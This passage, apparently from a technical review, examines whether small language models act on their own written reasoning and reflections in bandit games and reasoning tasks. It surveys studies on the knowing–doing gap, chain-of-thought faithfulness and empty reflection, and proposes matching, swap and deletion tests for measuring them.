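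Gemma2 27B is too large to count as a small model here. The researchers left the 2B and 9B versions out of this test because those models had trouble calculating the scores and putting them in the required format. A separate test suggests that copying may be a bigger problem for the smallest model. It used histories in which the last action was repeated up to 100 extra times, and measured which button the model favoured next. Gemma2 2B favoured the most frequent button in 96% of cases, even though another button in the history had given higher rewards, compared with 14% for Gemma2 27B. If a small model writes that B is best and then presses A, one possible cause is therefore how often A appears in the prompt.

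Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payoffs that followed from their own written reasoning. The share of available buttons that Gemma2 2B tried rose by 12 percentage points. In histories with up to ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias remained strong with more repetitions. The researchers report lower regret (the payoff lost by not always pressing the best button) for both models, but mention one comparison where the untrained 9-billion-parameter model did better.

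The paper concludes that training narrowed the knowing–doing gap, but the researchers report measuring that gap only in the original 27-billion-parameter model, not in any of the trained models. The trained models played better, but they may have reasoned better, acted on their reasoning more often, or both.

### Conversion rates in a 7-billion-parameter model

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about scientific papers by writing a plan before they start searching. To see whether this narrowed the knowing–doing gap, the researchers ran a similar test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training. The test used a game with three buttons, again with 64 games of 50 steps. The table compares the results with those for Gemma2 27B. All rows except the last give shares of all steps.

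| | Qwen2.5-7B | PaperGuide-7B | Gemma2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 13.7% | 16.5% | 90.3% |
| Correct reasoning and matching action | 5.7% | 8.3% | 21.6% |
| Correct reasoning and a different action | 8.0% | 8.2% | 68.7% |
| No correct reasoning | 86.3% | 83.5% | 9.8% |
| Conversion rate (second row divided by first) | 41.6% | 50.3% | 23.9% |

The conversion rate is the chance that the model acts on its reasoning when the reasoning is correct. Training raised it by almost nine points, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a narrower gap between reasoning and action. But the share of all steps where the model reasoned correctly and then chose something else hardly changed, going from 8.0% to 8.2%. The trained model reasoned correctly more often, and it acted on its reasoning in most of the additional cases.

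The evidence for the improvement is also weaker than it would be if every step were independent. The steps come from 64 games, and a model that fails to use its calculations in one round may well fail to use them in the next. The conversion rates correspond to about 182 of 438 steps before training and 266 of 528 after it, a difference that would be unlikely to be chance if the steps were independent.

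A model that pressed one of the three buttons at random would match its reasoning a third of the time, so a match rate of 41.6% is not far above chance. Random guessing would also identify the highest-scoring button a third of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 13.7% of steps. This may be because many of its calculations were missing or unreadable and counted as wrong, the same formatting problem that can distort accuracy scores. If so, the low figure partly measures whether the model followed the required format.

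Even if these figures are accurate, inconsistency is a minor problem for this model. Making it act on every correct calculation would raise its share of optimal actions by at most eight percentage points, because it had no correct calculation to act on in 86.3% of steps. Gemma2 27B had a lower conversion rate and could improve much more. Deciding what to fix therefore requires knowing the share of all steps affected as well as the conversion rate.

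Both tests check for contradictions only where the reasoning is correct, so they miss those that follow incorrect reasoning. For example, a model might wrongly calculate that A is best and then press C.

### Acting against a stated probability

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used a measure that covers every readable response, whether or not the model's reasoning is right. They tested three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and three Gemma 4 models with 5.1, 8 and 12 billion. All but the 12-billion-parameter model are within the small range. Each model read a description of a case, gave the probability of an event and chose whether to act.

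In one case, a university student had passed none of their first-year courses, and the model had to decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to help a student who then dropped out would cost 1,000. If $p$ is the probability of dropping out, support has an expected cost of $100(1-p)$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $1000p$. Support is the better choice whenever

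$$p \ge \frac{100}{100+1000} \approx 0.09$$

A model that estimates the risk at 30% should offer support, because that has an expected loss of 70, compared with 300 for doing nothing. If its final output is to do nothing, that output contradicts its reasoning, even if 30% was a poor estimate.

When the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Larger models did only slightly better. Choosing randomly between the two options would produce a contradiction half the time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the contradiction rate to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but the rate for the smaller models was still 15% to 50%.

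When both mistakes cost the same and the model gives a probability of exactly 50%, either decision is reasonable, but the scoring rule counts inaction as an error. Only one of the five cost pairs in the study had equal costs, so these ties can't explain most of the errors.

The stated probabilities also shifted when the costs appeared, although the evidence hadn't changed. This is a different problem from choosing against a stated probability. If a model gives its probability in one session and its decision in another, a mismatch might only mean that the probability changed in between. A test for inconsistency therefore has to take the reasoning and the output from the same response.

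Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on worked examples. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it, so the training taught consistency without supplying better estimates. This training reduced contradictions in all the models when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step, the three larger models contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of problems presented similarly to the training examples.

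The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole type of presentation, such as bets and trades, direct answers still had error rates of 16% to 43% on that type. Three models that used step-by-step reasoning did worse on it than before training. A model that has learned to follow its reasoning in one game may therefore need retesting if the harness changes the wording.

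A consistent model must also recognise when it lacks the information to decide. The researchers removed one or both costs from half of the problems and replaced them with irrelevant text. Before training, the models that answered directly identified which costs, if any, were missing in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. Training the models on this task raised the scores for direct answers to at least 85%. On the complete problems, these models contradicted themselves less often than before training, but still did so in 12% to 27% of cases, compared with 2% to 18% for models trained only on complete problems with step-by-step reasoning. Using one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision worked best for five of the six models.

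### Right answers from faulty steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) examines the reasoning behind correct final answers. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B wrote 10,734 step-by-step reasoning traces about school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and questions that require combining facts from several documents (HotpotQA). Three larger language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8. The table shows the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning.

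| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average of the three | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Advani describes the reasoning in these cases as "fundamentally flawed", but the threshold also covers milder faults. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages 0.8 and doesn't. The judges agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could still have been wrong. The figures are good evidence that small models often reach correct answers through imperfect steps, but it is less clear how often the reasoning was worthless.

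In Advani's own example, a model has to find 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, states that the result is 12, and answers 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model made two errors that cancel out. The output is still consistent with the reasoning, because both give 12. A checker who corrected the multiplication would get 16 and wrongly report a contradiction. To test for inconsistency, the checker has to accept the model's intermediate results, even the false ones.

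Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer matters more in a reflection loop than in a single exam. The harness may save the reasoning as part of a successful attempt, and the model will then read it again when working on a problem where the errors don't cancel out. Advani manually sorted 1,000 flawed steps. Of those written without any intervention, 60% were errors in calculation or in applying facts, and another 25% contained invented information. The claim-by-claim check for hallucinations is the right check for both kinds of error. Asking the models to criticise or verify their own steps tended to lower the scores slightly, so it wasn't a substitute for an outside check.

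### Testing whether the reasoning drives the answer

A model may settle on an answer early and write a justification that has no effect on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. How much the models depended on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

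In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran later experiments of this kind with gpt-oss-20b, which has twice the maximum number of parameters for a small model. The model had to cross a grid, pick up a key and open a door to reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as input, wrote its reasoning and moved in one of four directions.

The researchers first estimated how far the model's actions fell short of what its own beliefs and preferences implied. They decoded its beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible state. The belief–action gap is then

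$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $a$ is the chosen move, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from it, $g$ is the inferred value of that state, and the average is over the states the model might believe it is in. If moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and the model moves up, with a value of 0.3, the gap is 0.5.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced the model to move before reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so a clearer picture of the grid doesn't explain the improvement. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted these values separately for the two conditions, which makes the size of the drop uncertain.

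The experiments on the written reasoning are easier to interpret. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The probability of its final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, which in the median case happened about halfway through. So the earlier reasoning could change the decision, but much of the later text came after the model had settled on a move.

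The researchers also placed reasoning about one position after the description of another, where the model had originally made a different move. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move. The written reasoning clearly influenced the choice, but a model that follows reasoning about the wrong position would presumably also follow reasoning that relies on an invented payoff.

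Another test added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where its confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. However, the added sentence named a move, so the model may have copied the name or followed the suggestion. Changing a fact that the move follows from is a better test of reasoning.

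### A blind reader for the button game

To look for contradictions in the button game, one can save 200 responses and remove those in which the harness couldn't find a valid button. Some harnesses choose a random action in these cases, as Schmied's did on up to about 3% of steps. With three buttons, two out of three of these random actions would look like contradictions.

A reader then works out which button the reasoning supports. The reader sees the game's instructions and the reasoning, but not the payoffs or the model's answer. Someone who saw the payoffs might correct the model's mistakes without noticing, and someone who saw the answer might look for reasons to agree with it. The reader may also reply that the reasoning supports two buttons equally or supports none, and those replies don't count as contradictions.

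The green button example shows why it helps to run this check twice. The first time, the harness removes every sentence that states a choice, such as "so A is best", and leaves only the facts and calculations. The second time, it puts those sentences back. If the calculations support B but the stated choice and the output are both A, the model drew the wrong conclusion from its own numbers. If the calculations support B and the stated choice is B, but the output is A, the model failed to output the choice it had stated.

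A language model can read the reasoning if somebody checks a sample by hand. It is simpler to ask for reasoning in a form that a rule can interpret, as Yamin and colleagues did. The prompt could tell the model to estimate the payoff of each button, state whether it is exploring, and then name its choice. A program can then compare the estimates with the choice. But this changes the prompt, so the result may not hold for the original loop.

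A choice that seems to contradict the reasoning may be sensible exploration, but it is still inconsistent if the reasoning doesn't support it. If the model writes "C has had only one try, so it is worth another" and presses C, the choice follows from the reasoning. If it writes only that B has the best average and then presses C, the output is inconsistent, even if C was worth trying. Exploration also can't explain most of Gemma2 27B's contradictions, in which its calculations called for an untried button and it pressed a familiar one.

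Some harnesses add their own exploration. In one of Schmied's experiments, the harness replaced 10% of the model's actions with random ones. In a game with three buttons, that alone would make almost 7% of actions differ from the model's choice. The log should therefore record both the button the model named and the button the harness pressed, and the test should use the button the model named.

Random sampling can also produce contradictions. If the reasoning supports B and the model gives B a probability of 90%, the software will still pick another button about one time in ten. To measure this, the harness can keep the reasoning fixed and draw the final answer another 20 times. Suppose 150 of the 200 responses have readable reasoning that supports a single button, and 30 of those 150 output a different one. If most of the repeated draws give the supported button for 18 of the 30, sampling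 probably caused those 18 contradictions, and always taking the most likely button would fix them. In the other 12, or 8% of the 150, the contradiction persists across repeated draws.

Random sampling doesn't explain the main findings above. The response with the green button came from greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. Yamin and colleagues did sample randomly, but with the same sampling settings, the larger models contradicted themselves far less often when they reasoned step by step.

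Stated beliefs vary from sample to sample too. Yamin's team averaged five estimates made before the costs appeared and compared them with one made afterwards. If $\sigma_A$ is the spread of a single estimate before the costs appear and $\sigma_C$ the spread afterwards, then even a model whose belief hadn't changed would show an average difference of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

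If both spreads are 0.10, the difference expected from noise alone is 0.09, so a measured difference of that size would not be evidence of a shift. The models' actual shifts were well above the level expected from noise.

When the reasoning and output agree, the reasoning may still have had no effect on the output. A quick first check is to make the model choose before it writes anything. If it makes the same choice as it does after reasoning, cutting the reasoning short won't reveal much, so the truncation test needs cases where the model chooses differently with and without reasoning.

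Editing the reasoning is more informative, but the payoff table is still in the prompt. If someone changes "B averages 4.5 and A averages 2" to "A averages 4.5 and B averages 2" and the model still presses B, it may have ignored its reasoning or correctly noticed that the edited version was false. One way to separate the effects of the reasoning and the table is to test both versions of the reasoning with the original table and with one that swaps the payoffs of A and B. The reasoning should end before it states a choice, so that the model can't copy it. The table shows hypothetical results for 50 draws from each of the four combinations.

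| Payoff table favours | Reasoning favours | Presses of B if the reasoning drives the choice | Presses of B if the payoff table drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 48 | 48 |
| B | A | 5 | 46 |
| A | B | 45 | 4 |
| A | A | 2 | 2 |

If the results resemble the third column, better reasoning should improve the model's choices, and false reasoning will make them worse. If they resemble the last column, the model is choosing based on the payoffs and its written reasoning has little effect, so correcting that reasoning is unlikely to change which button it presses.

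## Testing whether reflection is empty

A reflection can pass all the earlier checks because it says nothing specific. For example, "I should review my past choices carefully and make a better decision this time" states no payoff that could be false and recommends no button that the output could contradict. Calling such a reflection formalism requires showing that it doesn't depend on the case, so the model would have written much the same after any other round, and that it has no effect, so deleting or replacing it doesn't change later choices.

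An unchanged answer or generic text is, on its own, only weak evidence that a reflection is empty. "B averages 4.5, so B is still the best choice" is specific and true, but it changes nothing if the model was already going to press B, the correct answer. "Check the arithmetic again" fits every case, but it may still lead a model to find a mistake.

### Matching reflections to their cases

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how much small models' reasoning depended on the case as they trained the models by reinforcement learning to solve puzzles, cross grids and answer maths questions. As training went on, the reasoning stayed fluent and varied but became much the same for every case, which the researchers call "template collapse". They studied reasoning during training, not reflection by a model with fixed weights, but their measurement works for any text that a model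 writes in response to a case.

Varied wording can hide the collapse because researchers usually measure variety by entropy, which compares texts written for the same input. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input it came from, and $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for a fixed input. Suppose a model has eight stock sentences about learning from mistakes and picks one uniformly at random after every round. Its entropy for a fixed input is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, which seems to indicate varied reasoning, but the mutual information is zero. If the model instead wrote a different fixed sentence for each of eight equally common positions, its entropy for a fixed input would be zero and the mutual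 information would be 2.08 nats.

Mutual information has no simple formula for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of inputs and the reasoning that the model wrote for each. The model then computes how probable each piece of reasoning is after each input. A match is correct if the reasoning is most probable after the input it was written for. With 64 inputs, guessing would be correct 1.56% of the time, and accuracy falls toward that level as the reasoning turns into templates.

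A finer version uses the size of the difference. For a text $z_i$ that the model wrote for input $x_i$, in a batch of $P$ inputs, it is

$$\log p(z_i \mid x_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(z_i \mid x_j)$$

If the sentence "B averages 4.5 and A averages 2" has a log-probability of −20 after its own payoff table and −40 after each of 63 others, the difference is 4.16 nats, or $\ln 64$, the largest possible value. A stock sentence with a log-probability of −25 after every table gives a difference of zero.

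Across runs with different training settings, the best of the information measures had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Valid formatting was not a reliable sign of useful reasoning either, since some runs kept an almost perfect format while their mutual information was low. Higher information scores did not always accompany better results. In one comparison on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a run that scored 0.20 on an information measure solved 16.8% of the puzzles, and a run that scored 0.83 solved 12.9%. A close match between a model's reasoning and its input only rules out the use of a template, because the model can restate the input in detail and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

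The proposed cause is training on problems where every attempt earns about the same reward. The training software samples several attempts at a problem and adjusts the model's weights in proportion to how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average. If 16 attempts all fail, these adjustments are zero. The update then comes entirely from other terms in the training objective, which keep the model close to its starting behaviour and its wording varied. These terms act the same way on every problem, so the update contains nothing specific to this one. Fairly direct evidence comes from a model with 3 billion parameters, which solved 21.1% of Sokoban puzzles when each update used only the quarter of puzzles with the most varied rewards, and 11.0% when it used only the quarter with the least varied rewards.

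To address this, the software ranks the problems by the variance of their rewards at each training step and leaves out those with the lowest variance. This raised the average score on four tasks by 4 to 7 points for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly through large gains on one or two of the tasks. This method doesn't help someone using a finished model, but the matching test does.

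For a reflection loop, the test should be adjusted so that the candidate inputs contain only the instructions and the payoffs, without the model's earlier reflections. Otherwise the copying effect makes a new reflection more probable after the history it repeats, and even a stock sentence can match its source perfectly. With 64 positions, the model has to score 4,096 combinations of reflection and input, but it doesn't have to generate any text.

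### A checklist that changed one answer in 120 runs

The matching test can't show whether a reflection had any effect. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) examined this by counting how often reflection changed an answer. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B each attempted ten problems from each of six areas, including competition maths, financial tables and household planning. After every three steps, they were prompted to go through a checklist on the state of their work, its consistency, their assumptions, their direction and whether to continue.

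Of 100 checklists that Qwen filled in, 90 were formulaic. A typical one listed no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and described the work as on track. Eight of the 100 identified a real problem or led to a change of approach. In 60 runs per model, reflection changed none of Llama's answers and one of Qwen's, which was wrong both before and after. With so few runs, the true rate of changed answers could be as high as 9% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

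The models also approved wrong answers in their checklists. On the financial questions, all of Qwen's checklists were formulaic, and neither model answered any question correctly. Models generally seem to judge their own work leniently. When Huang tried other ways of having these two models verify their answers, they accepted between 76% and 98% of the wrong ones.

Counting signs of self-examination would have made the reflection look much better. By Huang's measure, Qwen pointed out a contradiction in 52% of its runs with the checklist, compared with 10% for the same method without it. Some of that increase may occur because the checklist asks about contradictions.

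Empty reflection can also do harm. Llama got stuck repeating the same phrase in 23% of runs with the checklist, and 25% of its runs hit the length limit. Deleting an empty reflection can therefore improve the answers just by freeing up room, so a fair test compares the reflection with other text of the same length.

To fix this, Huang moved the checking out of the model. In the final harness, ordinary code sorts each problem by type and sends it to a suitable tool, such as a Python interpreter or a program that tracks the state of a simulated household. The average score across five areas rose by 7 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 29 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with a single step-by-step answer. The gains for four other models fell between these two.

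The gains came from the tools, so they aren't evidence that better reflection would work. An earlier version of the harness kept reflection and added a structured record of goals, assumptions and evidence for the model to inspect. The two open models averaged 15.0% with it, the same as with a single step-by-step answer. On 84% of problems, the record contained no evidence because the model hadn't supplied any. Replacing this setup with Python code for the maths and finance problems raised the average to 28.0%. None of the six models is known to be small. Two have about 70 billion parameters, and the makers of the others haven't published their sizes.

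### Formatting diagnoses from an 8-billion-parameter model

Zhou's experiment with Qwen3-8B is closer to the loop in question. The model had to diagnose its failures using a fixed schema of five error types, and it blamed formatting 96 times out of 100. These labels can give the model very little information about the case, because a text can't carry more information about its source than its own entropy. Five equally common labels would have an entropy of 1.61 nats, but labels split 96 to 4 have only 0.17. However, the model also added a correction rule to each label in free text, which could be quite specific.

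The same model's accuracy was 50% when it reflected in free text and 38% when it used the schema. With the schema, it missed 23 questions that it had answered correctly with free text, and correctly answered 11 that it had missed. Zhou reports p ≈ 0.059 from McNemar's test with a correction for small samples. Without the correction, the formula given earlier gives $z=-2.06$ and a p-value of about 0.04, so whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the correction.

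The choice of questions may have exaggerated the drop. Zhou picked 55 questions because free-text reflection had solved them on a later trial and 45 because it had failed on them. Some of the 55 successes were presumably luck, so a second run of free-text reflection would fail on a few of them. Free-text reflection scored 50% rather than 55%, so Zhou may have rerun it, in which case the choice of questions matters less.

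A bigger problem is that many of the formatting diagnoses may have been right, because the scoring required an exact match. For a question about how many centuries the builders of some cliff dwellings had worked, the expected answer was "three centuries", so the model's answer, "Three", was marked wrong. When it reflected in free text, the model correctly identified the phrasing as the only problem, but then answered "Three" again. With the schema, it identified formatting as the problem, wrote a rule that gave the exact wording "Three centuries", and succeeded on the next trial.

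Zhou acknowledges that exact matching probably accounts for much of the pattern. As models improve, a growing share of the answers still marked wrong are correct but worded differently from the reference answer. Each attempt was also limited to 1,024 tokens. In one published transcript, the model's free-text first attempt consists entirely of back-and-forth reasoning about which band, Lawson or American Music Club, had more members, and it breaks off mid-sentence. An attempt that breaks off before the answer does have a formatting problem, but one that a higher token limit would fix.

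The schema version of that question is the one where the model attributed its failures to formatting twice before it identified a deeper error and succeeded. The transcript suggests that reflection didn't produce the correct answer, although Zhou presents this as a delayed success for reflection. The model's second attempt already ended in "Lawson", the correct answer, but the harness marked it as a failure. In the next reflection, the model made the specific but mistaken claim that the other band probably had more members. On the last attempt, it discussed that claim, went back to the text, rightly rejected the claim and answered "Lawson" again.

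So the 96% figure doesn't establish formalism. To find out how many of the diagnoses were empty, one would have to remove the correct answers that were scored as wrong and the attempts that ran out of tokens, then check what cause the model gives for each remaining failure.

### Reflective phrases learned by imitation

Small models often learn to reason from the written reasoning of larger ones, a process called distillation, and they easily pick up the phrases of reflection this way. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested how much of the benefit of distillation comes from style alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 32B on about 18,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. They made a second set by prompting GPT-4o, which has no such training, to imitate the style. They listed phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check"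 in the prompt and told the model to backtrack as much as possible.

Both sets helped a great deal, the imitation almost as much as the original. With the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, the 3-billion-parameter model gained more than 31 points on a test of 500 maths problems. With either set, the 8-billion-parameter model more than tripled its score on the AIME, though that test has only 30 problems. Even when Lippmann and Yang altered the imitation solutions to reach wrong answers, the trained models scored higher than the untrained ones. A small model can therefore learn to write "Let me check" from examples in which the checking failed. This doesn't prove that content is irrelevant, because a solution with a wrong ending can still contain many sound steps.

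Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, measured what such phrases do once a model has learned them. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Gemma 4 models on maths and science problems that each model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They found 13,400 places where a model had written one of nine expressions, such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively". From each place, they let the model continue eight times after the phrase and eight times with all nine expressions banned. The effect of the phrase is the difference in success:

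$$\Delta V = V_{\text{phrase}} - V_{\text{banned}}$$

Reflective phrases such as "wait" were common even in the smallest models, but their positive effect on success grew substantially with model size.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues interrupted wrong solutions and inserted a short text. Where the model had never reached the right answer from the point of interruption, a generic doubt such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped modestly. A relevant hint, written by a much larger model without giving away the answer, helped far more. A hint written for an unrelated problem helped little. This comes close to a swap test, because the two kinds of hint differed only in relevance. However, the hints contained outside knowledge that a model's own reflections usually lack. Smaller models also benefited less from the relevant hints, so even a good reflection may have little effect in a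 small model.

Frequent reflective phrases can be a sign that an answer is wrong. *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared distilled Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on AIME problems. Reflective phrases were far more frequent in wrong answers than in right ones, especially in the smaller models. Some of the difference arises because wrong answers were also much longer, and harder problems presumably lead to both more errors and more reflective phrases.

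When the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the reflective passages, the smallest model's accuracy on the 500 maths problems rose from 83.2% to 89.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model, which already scored 92.8%, gained only 0.2 points. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote about a fifth of the text. Having it write the same share at random places would show whether the improvement depended on it writing the reflective passages.

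### What confirming reflections contribute

Reflection that only confirms an answer may still be useful. *First Try Matters* analysed 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers marked each candidate answer in a solution and treated all the text after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

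The researchers also ran something like a deletion test on Qwen3-8B. They used a small detector to find the first candidate answer and stopped the reasoning there. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, while the number of tokens fell by 30%. The detector's mistakes may account for part of the loss. This model's reflection is not empty, even though nine tenths of it confirms what is already there, because the rare corrections added a few points of accuracy. Nobody knows in advance which reflection will produce a correction.

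*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in Qwen3-8B's long chains of reasoning with the later ones on the AIME 2025 problems. Excluding cases where both were right, the later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one 15.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 5.4% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with *First Try Matters*, where stopping early on AIME 2025 lowered the same model's score by 5.8 points. The two studies may be counting different things, since a faulty later solution does harm only if the model adopts it as its final answer.

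Jiang and colleagues also describe "fake corrections", in which a model edits its text but keeps reasoning from the same faulty logic. They inserted prompts that pointed out an early error. While the model was still on its first solution, it really corrected the error 67.1% of the time and made a fake correction 32.4% of the time. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and outright refusals to 31.1%, which leaves about 5% for real corrections. Comparing the wording before and after reflection would count a fake correction as an effect, so the outcome to measure is the decision.

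Checks can be shallow because of how the model was prompted. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that large reasoning models mostly double-check an answer by looking it over, and seldom examine why an error happened or whether to change strategy. Prompting for a richer kind of reflection fixed 43 of 62 failed self-corrections, though a plain retry would presumably have fixed some of those too.

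Training on reflective text can help even if the reflections themselves do little. *First Try Matters* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on correct solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of training tokens the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest solutions than on the shortest. Better first answers contributed 3.75 of those points, and reflection contributed 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions help by showing several ways to solve the same problem.

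They then tried to teach correction directly by varying the share of training examples in which the solution recovers from a wrong answer. Raising that share from none to all barely changed the chance of correcting a wrong answer, which went from 5.0% to 5.3% for Llama and from 4.1% to 3.6% for Qwen. Reflective training data can therefore improve a small model even if the reflections it writes rarely correct anything.

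### A swap test for the button game

A swap test puts a reflection written for one case into the prompt for another. If the model makes the same choices with the swapped reflection as with the right one, the reflection's content is not guiding those choices.

Suppose that, in the position from the earlier examples, the model wrote "B averages 4.5 and A averages 2. C has had only one try." In a second position, the same payoffs belong to different buttons, and the model wrote "C averages 4.5 and B averages 2. A has had only one try." The harness puts the second reflection into the first prompt and leaves the payoff table unchanged. It also deletes any sentence that recommends a button, such as "I should press C", so that the copying effect isn't mistaken for use of the content.

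With 100 such positions, each reflection can appear once in its own position's prompt and once in another's. The two sets of prompts then contain the same reflections and differ only in whether each reflection fits its position. The paired positions should have different best buttons, because otherwise a swapped reflection could still point to the right one.

The test also needs a version with no reflection and a version with one generic reminder, padded to the usual length of a reflection. Swapping reflections alone can't show whether a stock phrase is a useful reminder. If every reflection is "I should review my choices carefully", swapping them leaves every prompt the same, so the choices can't change.

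The table gives hypothetical figures for four patterns that might result if the harness draws ten presses for each prompt. Each figure is the percentage of presses on the best button.

| Text added to the payoff table | No use of the reflection | Reminder effect | Use with checking | Use without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Generic reminder | 50 | 60 | 51 | 50 |
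| The position's own reflection | 51 | 61 | 70 | 70 |
| Another position's reflection | 50 | 60 | 49 | 24 |

The column headed "No use of the reflection" covers results where the reflection text has no effect. If the reflections also fail to match their positions in the matching test, they are empty, which is formalism. If they match well, as "B averages 4.5 and A averages 2" would, the model is writing sound reflections but not using them, so making them more specific won't help.

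If the reflection acts only as a reminder, it helps, but a fixed sentence in the prompt would help as much without the model having to generate a reflection. The last two columns both show that the reflection's content matters. A wrong reflection does little harm to a model that checks it against the payoff table, but it leads a model that doesn't check to press the wrong button. An invented payoff would mislead the second model just as easily.

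The positions must leave room for improvement. If the model presses the best button 95% of the time without reflection, even an excellent reflection can add almost nothing, and the result will look like formalism. It makes sense to choose positions where the model is right about half the time. The harness should then draw fresh presses for the no-reflection baseline. Positions picked for poor results tend to do better on a second try by chance, so reusing the presses that were used to pick them would make any reflection look helpful.

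A small measured difference also does not prove that there is no difference. Own and swapped reflections should be compared position by position, as in the earlier tests. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points across positions, 100 positions give a standard error of 3 points. A measured difference of 1 point is then compatible with a true effect between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 7. Halving that range takes 400 positions. It is best to decide before the test how large an effect must be to matter, perhaps 3 points, and to call the reflections ineffective only if the whole range lies below that threshold.

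Tests on frozen positions measure only how a reflection affects the next press. A reflection such as "Payoffs vary, so one press is too little to judge a button by" might change nothing in round 7 but still prevent a mistake in round 12. To measure delayed effects, the harness can run whole games in which the model always sees either its own reflections or those from another game. Both versions use the same payoffs, fixed in advance, so the harness can compare their totals.

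## Deciding which failure explains a run

A single bad run can fail several of these tests. For example, the reflection may misstate a payoff and hardly change in wording from round to round, while the model keeps pressing the same button. Each problem suggests a different repair, so the choice of repair depends on which one explains the lost points.

### The order of the tests

A sensible order is:

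1. Can the harness read the answer?
2. Can the model do the task when it has a correct history?
3. Does the reflection contain false claims about the record?
4. Does the output follow from the reasoning?
5. Does the content of the reflection affect the choice?
6. Does the model repeat text merely because it is in the prompt?

The first test is whether the answers are readable, because all the later tests count answers. In its classification of agent failures, *MemGen* (2025) likewise separates badly formatted answers and unparseable tool calls from actions that contradict the agent's reasoning.

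The ability test can save the most work, because better reflections won't help a model that chooses badly from an accurate history. Deleting the reflections is not enough to test ability. The agent in *Honest Lying* still failed 14 tasks with an empty memory, and the paper attributed all 14 failures to a lack of ability. But the agent solved one of these tasks, examining a mug under a desk lamp, once a program listed its failed actions in the prompt. In this case, the model may have lacked only information that a correct history would contain.

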